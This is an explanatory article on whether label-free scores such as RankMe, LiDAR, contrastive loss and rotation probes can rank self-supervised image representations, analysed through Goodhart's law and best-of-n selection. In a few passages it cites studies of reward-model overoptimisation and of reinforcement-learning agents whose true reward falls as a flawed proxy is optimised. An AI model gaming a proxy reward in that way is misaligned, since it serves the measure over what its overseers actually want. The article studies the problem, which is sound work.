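# Can label-free scores be trusted to rank self-supervised representations?

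## What are label-free scores, and why are they used?

A label-free score is a number that estimates how good a machine-learning model's internal features are, without labelled examples of the tasks those features will serve. People compute it from the features or from the training loss. Such scores matter most in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabelled data by solving a task made from the data itself, such as filling in a masked word or matching two crops of one photograph. The network produces a representation, a list of numbers for each input, that later systems use to classify images or outline organs in a scan. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* that this approach is especially useful in fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive and the eventual task may be unknown. The lack of labels also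 makes it hard to tell whether the training worked.

### One image, two views

Researchers designed many of these scores for joint-embedding methods, which train a network to give matching outputs for related views of one input. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind.

The training program makes two copies of a photograph, say of a dog, and randomly alters each one by cropping out a patch, resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. One of the resulting views might show a greenish ear and the other a blurry flank. Both views pass through the same two-part network. The encoder, here the standard image network ResNet-50, turns each view into 2,048 numbers, and the projector, a much smaller network, turns those into 128. The encoder's output is called the representation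 and the projector's output the embedding, though people casually mix up the two words. Some scores use the representation and others use the embedding, and the results differ.

SimCLR computes its loss on the embeddings. A batch of N images yields 2N views, and the task is to pick out each view's partner from the other 2N − 1. For views i and j of the same photograph, with embeddings z, the loss is

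−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/T) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/T) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) and T is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss falls as partners move together and views of other photographs move away. At no point does anyone supply the word "dog".

Chen and colleagues discard the projector after training because a classifier built on the representation was over ten percentage points more accurate than one built on the embedding. They attribute this to matching two altered views, which removes information about whatever the alterations change, including colour and orientation. A later task may need that information. To check this explanation, they added random rotations to the training views and then trained small classifiers to recover the rotation. The classifier was right 67.6%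 of the time using the representation and 25.6% using the embedding, compared with 25% for guessing.

Matching alone has a trivial solution, called complete collapse, in which every input gets the same output. SimCLR prevents this by pushing the embeddings of different photographs apart, and other joint-embedding methods use other means, such as a penalty on how the embeddings vary together. A milder failure, dimensional collapse, can still occur. The features then vary along only a few of the available directions, like points in a room that all lie on one sheet of paper. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR for 100 passes through ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the 128-number embeddings had no spread in a number of directions. When they trained without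 a projector, the representation also showed dimensional collapse, so the projector seems to protect it.

### Where the labels come back in

The usual test of a representation is the linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting features, typically for about 100 passes through the data. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images is then used as a measure of the representation's quality. A linear classifier can do little on its own, so high accuracy has to come mostly from the features.

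A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. For each new image, it finds the k labelled images with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) suggests this is arguably the most direct test and the one that needs the least compute. Fine-tuning is among the tests that need the most, because it retrains the whole network on the labelled task. Balestriero and colleagues report that some fine-tuning recipes take between 0.2 and 2 times the compute of the original self-supervised training.

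All of these tests need labels, even though the training did not. The program creates the training views itself, so the correct pairs are available without labels. But whether dogs should be represented far from wolves, or whether breed matters more than pose, depends on the later task, and somebody has to supply that information.

The tests can also give conflicting results. The inventors of masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, argued for fine-tuning, saying that linear-probe results do not track fine-tuning results. In heart ultrasound, *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026) reports that simple rules for reading the heart's outline from frozen features badly understated what a small trained decoder could recover from the same features. Every label-free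 score is meant to predict downstream performance, but that performance always depends on the test used, so a score could predict the results of one test well and another badly.

Developers also use labels before the final evaluation, when they choose training settings. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) observe in *RankMe* that developers tuned all the existing joint-embedding methods by hand using labelled results, mostly on ImageNet. For example, Chen and colleagues tried several strengths of colour distortion for SimCLR and ran a linear probe on each. Accuracy was 59.6% at the weakest setting and 63.2% at full strength, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. That combination became the default, so SimCLR's settings depend on labels even though its network trains without them. Someone who applies those settings to unlabelled microscope images has no equivalent way to check that they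 still suit the data.

### Four uses, from easy to hard

The easiest use of a label-free score is detecting failed runs, because the score only has to separate broken runs from working ones. If every image produces nearly the same features, the run has collapsed, and a crude statistic will show it. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) gives the example of SimSiam, a joint-embedding method whose developers used the standard deviation of the features to diagnose collapse.

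Choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, is harder because the last one is often not the best. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen methods on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each pixel. With every method, segmentation got worse late in training even though the loss had converged. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) calls the decay of pixel-level features during long training of large systems a "known yet unsolved issue" and offers a remedy. Testing every checkpoint with labels is slow, since a single segmentation test can take longer than a full pass of training. Dai and colleagues used their own label-free score to shortlist up to three checkpoints per run, and report an average gain of 3.0% in the overlap between predicted and true regions.

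But a score can also mislead within a single run. Kakati trained small encoders on synthetic images whose underlying factors were known, so a simple readout could measure how much the features revealed about those factors at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout worsened abruptly partway through and never returned to its peak. The loss kept falling, and most of the eleven label-free signals kept improving. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss did no better than taking the last one. These results show that a check for collapse can miss a real decline, but they come from one image generator and one cut-down training recipe, so they do not show how common the problem is.

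Label-free scores are also used to compare runs of one method with different hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the temperature T. The best-known score for this is RankMe, which estimates how many directions the features effectively use. Garrido and colleagues found that choosing hyperparameters by RankMe instead of by labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

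That figure is impressive, but the set-up is easier than a real deployment. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) call varying one setting while fixing the others "somewhat contrived", because previous work has already optimised the fixed ones. That work used labels, and a fairer test would vary every setting at once. They also ran that test, and the results are discussed below.

Ranking unrelated models is the hardest use of label-free scores. Public repositories now hold too many pretrained encoders for anyone to probe them all, so a score computed in minutes from unlabelled images would be very convenient. For this reason, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compare scores across 260 vision models in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. The models differ in architecture, training objective and number of features, and each of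 these can change a score for reasons unrelated to quality. RankMe, for instance, tends to rise with the number of features, so a network can score higher simply because it is wider. Repositories also rarely include the projector, which rules out any score that needs the embedding. Garrido and colleagues, who introduced RankMe, recommend using it only to compare runs of the same method.

### Agreement and regret

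To test a score, researchers compute it for a pool of models, measure each model's downstream performance with labels, and compare the two rankings. They usually do this with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). The size of the gaps between models doesn't affect it.

Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

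rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if the score and the labelled test put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Neither formula gives special weight to the top of the list, which is nearly all that matters to someone who has to pick one model. Selection regret is a useful measure in that case. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the test performance of the best candidate in the pool minus that of the candidate the selection method chose. The best candidate is the oracle's choice, the one a person would pick if they knew the labelled test results.

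Suppose five models come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Label-free score | Accuracy | Rank by score | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 45% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 55% | 1 | 2 |
| E | 40 | 70% | 2 | 1 |

The score misorders only one pair, D and E. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.8. Both correlations are high, but choosing the top-scored representation gives D, at 55%, instead of E, at 70%, so the selection regret is 15 percentage points.

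A score can also correlate poorly with the true ranking and still pick the best representation. If a score put E first and ranked the rest backwards, as A, B, C, D, rho would be 0 and tau would be −0.2, but the regret would be zero.

In practice, a score can correlate well with accuracy and still rank a poor model first. In their fairer test, Thilak and colleagues trained 20 models with randomly drawn settings, using I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden image regions from the visible ones. RankMe's tau against linear-probe accuracy was 0.83, but its top-ranked model reached only 53.4%, while the best in the pool reached 69.0%, a regret of 15.6 points. A variant of RankMe computed on altered views had the highest tau of all the scores tested, 0.90, yet its top-ranked model also reached 53.4%. One version of their own score, LiDAR, had a slightly lower tau of 0.86, and its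 top-ranked model reached 66.9%.

Thilak and colleagues prefer correlation as the main measure because a single top pick is noisy and one outlier can decide it. That concern is fair here, since this is one pool of 20 models and RankMe might have done better on another. Still, someone choosing a model ends up with the top pick, even if it is an outlier. Correlation is also easy to inflate. If a dozen failed runs are added to a pool, any score that separates failed runs from successful ones will order most of the pairs correctly, whether or not it can separate good models from very good ones. Regret doesn't show whether the whole pool is poor, since it is zero whenever the top-scoring model is the best one available, so Lin and colleagues report the oracle's performance separately.

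A label-free score may track quality among ordinary models but not among models chosen or trained for their high scores. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. A high correlation between score and quality among ordinary models does not rule this out.

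## How does selecting on an imperfect score make it mislead?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many adopted a target for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to a first-person account reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), apparently by the British economist Charles Goodhart, the worst breakdowns affected the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as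 the first reference to the law.

The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article about audits of British universities.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is downstream performance and the proxy is a label-free score. The paper describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

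In the *regressional* case, the score is partly error, so the encoder with the highest score also tends to have a large error. Among 100 encoders of similar accuracy, for example, one may have the highest RankMe because of the particular images used to compute it.

In the *extremal* case, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which people first checked the score. Effective rank might track accuracy among ordinary runs, where a low value indicates collapse, but not among runs whose features spread almost evenly over every direction.

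In the *causal* case, an intervention changes the score without changing quality. For example, a developer who notices that the best encoders are wide and have high RankMe scores might build a wider network that scores higher but is no more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives a similar example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but pushing for length produces longer answers that are no better.

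The *adversarial* case requires a second party with its own goals. For example, if a public repository ranked encoders by a label-free score, a company could tune its encoder to score well and attract downloads.

When someone only chooses among finished models, the score misleads mainly through the regressional and extremal mechanisms. Training a network to optimise the score is an intervention, so the causal mechanism can also apply.

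### Choosing the best of n

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer trains n models, scores each one and keeps the model with the highest score. Put the score S and the quality Q on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) E,

where E is standard normal noise, independent of S. Selecting on S does nothing to E, which still averages zero among the chosen models. The expected quality of the chosen model is therefore ρmₙ, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

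mₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Here φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of this integral, and a table from the University of Washington lists m₁₀ as 1.539. The oracle, which selects on Q directly, gets mₙ itself. With a correlation of 0.6, the results in standard deviations of quality are:

| Models tried | Quality, chosen by score | Quality, chosen by oracle | Shortfall |
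|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 3.85 | 1.54 |

Suppose that accuracy in the pool averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 models by score would then average 67.5%, against 72.5% for the oracle. With 10,000 models, which an automated search by AI agents might well produce, the figures are 71.6% and 79.3%. The expected selection regret grows from 5 points to 7.7, but the larger search still finds a better model on average. Trying more candidates never hurts on average in this setting, because the developer gets 60% of the oracle's average gain over the pool mean, however many candidates there are.

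The winner's score also exaggerates its quality. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) models the score as quality plus independent noise. It shows that if ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a share ρ² of the winner's lead is real and the remaining 1 − ρ² is noise. At a correlation of 0.6, 36% of the lead is real and 64% is noise. The paper calls the noise share "pure gaming", which seems too strong here, since the winner was partly lucky and nobody gamed the score.

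*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this looks like the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount each score for its expected error. The discount corrects the forecast, but if every score is equally noisy, it leaves the order unchanged and the developer picks the same model. Reducing the regret requires a more accurate score, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact score will still diverge somewhat from true quality among the highest-scoring models.

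### When quality falls

If score and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, tighter selection always raises expected quality. With other kinds of error it might not.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when a score equals quality plus a discrepancy and someone keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of candidates. When the discrepancy is independent of quality, the result depends mainly on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become rare.

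Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and we keep only the models that score above a high threshold m. A model of quality 1 passes if its error is at least m − 1, and a model of quality 0 passes if its error is at least m. The ratio of their probabilities of passing measures how strongly the threshold favours the better model.

- With normal errors, the ratio grows without limit as m rises, because each further step in error is much rarer than the last. The survivors are increasingly the good models.
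- With exponential errors, the ratio is constant. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further neither helps nor hurts, and expected quality levels off.
- With power-law errors, the ratio shrinks towards 1. If the density of errors falls as x^−3.5, the good model is about 5.7 times as likely to pass at m = 2, 1.27 times at m = 11 and only 1.03 times at m = 101.

When the score's errors follow a power law, almost every model above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error, which a bad model is nearly as likely to have as a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that expected quality first rises as the threshold increases, then drops sharply and ends up at the average of the unselected pool. A lower threshold would therefore select better models on average.

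El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors: keeping a fraction smaller than about √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counter-productive. That limit is about half the pool at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. For the correlation of 0.6 used above, the formula gives 1.33, which is more than the whole pool, so under this rule any selection could be counter-productive. The rule shouldn't be taken too literally, since the limit depends on how quality itself varies. When both quality and error follow power laws, they find that harm can begin only when selection is much stricter. If quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top-scoring candidates.

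These results hold in the limit of arbitrarily large error, which real label-free scores never reach because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and effective rank cannot exceed the number of features. The practical risk for a developer is that a few encoders in the pool have scores that are too high by much more than the real differences in quality. One such encoder is enough to cause a wrong choice, because selecting the highest score will pick it.

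Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error is independent of quality, and sort the possible outcomes into four types:

| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and quality approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed quality, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation near the top fades to zero, but quality still approaches its maximum | Normal quality, normal error |
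| Weak | Quality stays below its maximum | Bounded quality, exponential error |
| Strong | Quality sinks to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when quality is low |

In the best-of-n calculation, quality therefore keeps rising as n grows. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for the normal case when quality varies more than error. A correlation of 0.6 between score and quality fails that condition if the errors are independent of quality, because the error variance is then about 1.8 times the quality variance. But their formula still gives rising quality here, as it does whenever score and quality are positively correlated.

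El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for a negative correlation among the top candidates, which includes the case where quality falls back to the pool average. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions instead require quality to fall to its minimum.

In their example of that outcome, errors tend to be large when quality is low, so selection favors the worst candidates. The same could happen with representations. If an encoder were so bad that its features were mostly random noise, those features could vary in many directions and give it a high effective rank.

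### A curve with a peak

Quality can also fall without any random error, if the relationship between score and quality bends. This is the extremal mechanism at its simplest. Take an invented score s and suppose that accuracy, in per cent, is exactly 70 − (s − 7)²:

| Score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 45% | 61% | 69% | 70% | 69% | 61% | 45% | 21% |

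If early models all score between 0 and 7, a researcher who tests the score on them will find a rank correlation of 1 with accuracy. A later search that reaches a score of 10 returns a model with 61% accuracy when 70% was available, and one that reaches 14 returns a model no better than one scoring 0. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal cases to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal case harder to anticipate. Here, the only warning in the early data is a slight flattening near the top, which a rank correlation does not detect.

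Reinforcement learning offers some evidence of how often such peaks occur. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained agents in small simulated environments on a reward that differed from the true one, and varied how hard the training optimised it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, so most showed no such peak even with a flawed target. The frequency for label-free scores could be quite different.

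### Why a high correlation says little about the top

The bent curve also shows how a good overall correlation can hide a wrong ranking among the top models. For eleven models with integer scores from 0 to 10, Spearman's rho between score and accuracy is 0.75, which most people would consider good. But that agreement comes from the seven lowest scorers. The four highest scorers are in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy, and the top scorer is 9 points less accurate than the best model.

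Failed runs can inflate a real pool's correlation in the same way, and in the I-JEPA test described above, the score with the highest correlation still ranked a mediocre model first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example from a simulated recommendation system. Their measure underestimated how much past recommendations would change a user's tastes, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and selected the one that scored highest on the measure. Its true value was 986, while the best version in the pool reached 56,539. They say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 guarantees very little about the true value of the top-scoring version.

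One response is to give the highest-scoring models more weight when evaluating a score. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) does this for a related problem, choosing checkpoints of a model that has to work on a new kind of unlabelled data. It shows two sets of checkpoints with roughly the same Spearman correlation between score and accuracy, although one set contains many checkpoints with high scores and low accuracy. A weighted version of the correlation, which emphasises the high scorers, is much lower for that set. This helps anyone who has to pick a model, but it covers only the models already in the pool, not those that a later search will produce.

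A correlation computed only among the top models has the opposite problem, because it can fall sharply even when the relationship between score and quality hasn't changed. In the normal example, the correlation is 0.6 over the whole pool, 0.41 in the top half by score, 0.29 in the top tenth and 0.23 in the top hundredth. It falls because the scores of the selected models vary less, while the noise stays the same. After that it falls very slowly, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find, and reaches about 0.12 when only one model in 100 million is kept. At every cutoff, a score one standard deviation higher still goes with quality 0.6 standard deviations higher on average, with both standard deviations measured over the whole pool.

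### A weak score or a Goodhart effect?

A disappointing winner is therefore not enough to establish a Goodhart effect. The shortfall in the best-of-n table follows entirely from a correlation that was already 0.6 before any selection. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the four-part scheme, objects that the regressional case does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. This seems right historically, since Goodhart was describing relationships that had held and then stopped holding. The distinction also matters in practice, because a developer whose score was always weak needs a better one but can expect some benefit from selecting with the old one in the meantime, while a developer whose score breaks down under stronger selection needs to select less hard.

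Telling the two apart takes labelled results from two groups of models. The first should be models that nobody chose or trained for their scores, which show how much quality to expect at each score. The second should be models selected or optimised for their scores at several levels of pressure, such as the best of 10, of 100 and of 1,000. If the second group's quality matches the prediction from the first, the score was weak all along. If it falls further below that prediction as the pressure rises, the relationship between score and quality has changed.

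In the example with a mean accuracy of 60%, the predicted accuracy for the best of 100 was 67.5%. Winners that average around 67% would be consistent with a score that is merely weak, while an average of 58%, below that of the unselected pool, would be strong evidence of a Goodhart effect. A single winner is weak evidence either way, because its accuracy would vary by about 4 points between searches even if the normal model were exactly right. Averaging the winners of ten independent searches reduces that variation to about 1.3 points.

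Karwowski and colleagues' "normalised drop height" fits the second group well. It measures how far true performance falls from its peak to the point of maximum optimisation, on a scale from the worst possible performance to the best. A weak but stable score would show no drop beyond chance. The measure misses milder Goodhart effects, though, because quality can be well below the prediction and still be rising slowly.

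The most direct way to test whether a score affects downstream performance is to change the score deliberately. A researcher could take one training recipe, add a term that raises the score, and check whether downstream performance also improves. If it doesn't, the original correlation probably came from some other factor in the ordinary models, such as width or length of training.

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) shortlisted 16 of 64 hyperparameter configurations by ordinary validation accuracy, then chose the one with the best second score, which rewarded steady accuracy across the different kinds of training images. Both scores use labels, so the parallel with label-free scores is only partial. Compared with taking the top configuration by ordinary validation, this choice improved the second score on all 14 new test domains. Accuracy rose on five domains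 and fell on nine, with an average change of about +0.1 percentage points and an uncertainty range of roughly −0.7 to +1.0. These results show no clear benefit or harm, which is consistent with a weak signal and does not suggest that a once-reliable relationship broke. Zaveri fixed the selection rule before looking at the new data sets, a precaution worth copying because a rule developed and tested on the same results tends to look better than it is.

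*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know in advance the tail of the discrepancy or the breaking point where further optimisation becomes harmful. Researchers who compare encoders are better off because they can measure true accuracy on at least the tasks that have labels. But a developer with no labels for the eventual task faces much the same problem the paper describes, and has to hope that a breaking point measured on someone else's data also applies to the new data.

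## Can the training loss or an auxiliary task rank representations?

The loss from a self-supervised training run is already a label-free score. If the training task has right answers, such as the angle by which the program rotated a photograph, the run also produces an accuracy. Researchers call this kind of task a pretext task because nobody needs the answers. If better performance on the pretext task always meant a better representation, developers could keep the network that did best on it.

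### Pretext accuracy and architecture

Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained six image-network designs, at several widths, on four pretext tasks, including predicting an image's rotation and predicting how nine patches had been shuffled. They then evaluated the representations with linear probes on ImageNet. Within one design, networks with higher pretext accuracy tended to have higher probe accuracy, but this did not hold across designs. The widest version of VGG19, an older design, had the highest rotation accuracy, but its probe accuracy was only 22.7%. The highest probe accuracy among networks trained on rotation was 53.7%, so choosing by pretext accuracy would have given a selection regret of 31 points.

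Trained with labels, VGG19 reached 75.0% on ImageNet, about the same as the 74.4% of RevNet50, the design that did best on rotation. Kolesnikov and colleagues suspect that VGG19's last layers specialise in the pretext task and discard more general information, since its earlier layers gave better features. The other designs have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and their features kept improving up to the end of the network.

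### Tighter bounds on mutual information

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR seemed to have a better justification for using the loss as a score. The mutual information between two variables measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) = E[ log p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

If X and Y are the features of two views, and L is the basic contrastive loss over K independently drawn pairs, then the mutual information I(X; Y) is at least log K − L. A lower loss therefore raises the lower bound on the information the features share, and many researchers thought contrastive learning worked because it increased this shared information.

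Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested this explanation on handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They cut each image in half, treated the top and bottom as two views, and ran a linear probe on the features of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached about 85% accuracy.

They first used encoders that are reversible by design. A reversible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information is at its maximum whatever the network's weights are. Even so, the estimated bound and the probe accuracy both rose during training. They then trained a reversible encoder to make the linear probe fail, and the probe's accuracy fell below what it gets on raw pixels, even though the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier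 would probably perform poorly on its bits.

In a second experiment they varied the critic, the function that rates how well two feature vectors match (in SimCLR, a cosine similarity). A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound. This happened with one of the two bounds they tried, but the most flexible critic's representation barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the loosest bound and a better representation. They also trained two kinds of encoder to the same value of the bound, and the convolutional network clearly beat the plain one. Both reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

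These results show that a high value of the bound is not enough for a good representation and, like the VGG19 result, that the architecture matters a great deal. They all come from halves of small digit images, so they don't show how often the bound is misleading in practice.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed two scores in place of the single loss. They scale each feature vector f(x) to length 1, so that all features lie on the surface of a sphere, and define

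alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, where x and y are two views of one input, and

uniformity = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²), where x and x′ are drawn independently.

Alignment typically uses α = 2 and uniformity t = 2, and lower scores are better for both. Under complete collapse, both scores are 0, which is the best value for alignment and the worst for uniformity. Features spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another, which gives a uniformity of about −3.9.

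The two scores are closely related to the contrastive loss. As the number of non-matching examples M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/T) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E log E exp(f(x)·f(x′)/T),

where T is the temperature. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, where it is attainable, minimises the second. Because T appears in both terms, losses from runs at different temperatures are on different scales. Alignment and uniformity avoid that problem.

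The first evidence came from four groups of encoders: 306 trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs; 64 on indoor scenes with depth measurements; 45 on a 100-class part of ImageNet; and 108 on sentences from books. In scatter plots, the best encoders had low values of both scores, but Wang and Isola give no correlation coefficient. They trained every encoder on some mixture of the contrastive loss and the two scores, so the results are weak evidence about other training methods. With too much weight on alignment, the encoder collapsed completely, so failed runs may account for part of the trend.

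They also changed the scores directly, which is stronger evidence. Starting from an encoder trained at a poor temperature, they continued training on alignment alone, uniformity alone, or both. Improving only one made the other worse and lowered accuracy, while improving both raised accuracy steadily. So neither score is safe to use alone. Using them together requires a rule for weighing one against the other, which their definitions don't include. Without that rule, the scores can't rank two encoders when one has better alignment and the other has better uniformity.

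### Equal loss, different accuracy

Two encoders can have exactly the same contrastive loss and very different downstream accuracy. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives a simple example.

An input is a list of D numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label depends only on the first k. A view keeps those k numbers and multiplies all the others by one random number between 0 and 1. This changes only numbers that don't affect the label, but it preserves their signs, so a flexible enough encoder can recover the whole original input from any view. Views of different inputs therefore never coincide, and Saunshi and colleagues call such views disjoint.

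When views are disjoint, a bad encoder can be built from a good one:

1. Take an encoder whose features separate the classes well.
2. Shuffle the inputs at random, so that each input gets another as its stand-in.
3. Build a second encoder that works out which input a view came from, and outputs the features the first encoder would give to the same alteration of the stand-in.
4. Compare the losses. Views of one input are exactly as close together as before, and views of different inputs are as far apart on average. If all inputs are equally common, the loss is the same.
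5. Run a linear probe on the second encoder. The shuffle has scattered the classes at random, so the probe does little better than guessing.

Suppose an encoder places two dogs at 1 and 2 on a line and two cats at 3 and 4. A cut at 2.5 separates the dogs from the cats. If the second dog and the first cat swap places, the four positions and the average loss stay the same, but no single cut separates the dogs from the cats.

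With only four images a cut can still get three right. With many images and few features the probe has almost nothing to work with. For N inputs split evenly between two classes, and d features, the proof gives an error of at least

1/2 − O(√(d log N / N)).

If the unstated constant were 1, an encoder with 128 features and a million inputs would have an error of at least about 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

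The proof shows that bad encoders with a low loss exist, which leaves open whether training ever finds them. To see, Saunshi and colleagues trained several encoders on the example with the lists of +1 and −1:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, shuffled | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
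| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the three trained encoders, the one with the highest loss is the most accurate. A linear encoder cannot recover the signs, so it cannot represent the shuffled solution. Such limits, which come from the architecture or the training procedure, are called inductive biases.

The training loss can be a better guide to accuracy on real images. With the full set of SimCLR alterations on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, three different architectures had similar accuracy at similar losses. Their accuracy at similar losses differed more when the researchers left out cropping. The researchers then added a few random-looking pixels that identified each image. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the convolutional ResNet-18, but their accuracy was close to guessing. ResNet-18 ignored the extra pixels and did well.

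The standard alterations may not be much safer in principle. A classifier shown a new view could tell which of 5,000 images of the same class it came from more than 99.5% of the time, so ordinary views of different images are nearly disjoint too. Ordinary training avoids encoders with a low loss and poor accuracy mostly because of the networks it uses. With a modified network and training procedure, Saunshi and colleagues did find such encoders under the full SimCLR alterations.

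*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training pairs are not diverse enough, the contrastive loss cannot recover the structure behind the data, however much data there is, unless the architecture imposes some structure of its own. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a network of limited capacity finds the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This can be a benefit, but the loss value alone is not enough to tell which groupings the network found.

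### The rotation probe

An auxiliary task can also serve purely as a test. Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *SelfAugment*, first trained encoders with MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. They then froze each encoder, turned images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and trained a linear classifier to name the rotation from the features. The classifier's accuracy was the score. They tried the same with a jigsaw task and with predicting colours, and compared each score with an ordinary linear probe. Spearman's rho was:

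| Task | CIFAR-10 (61 models) | SVHN, house numbers (61 models) | ImageNet (43 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| Jigsaw | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| Colour | 0.612 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

When the ImageNet encoders were transferred to three other data sets, the label-free rotation score predicted their performance better than labelled ImageNet accuracy did. The rotation score's correlations with performance on those data sets were 0.968 to 0.988, compared with 0.936 to 0.952 for ImageNet accuracy.

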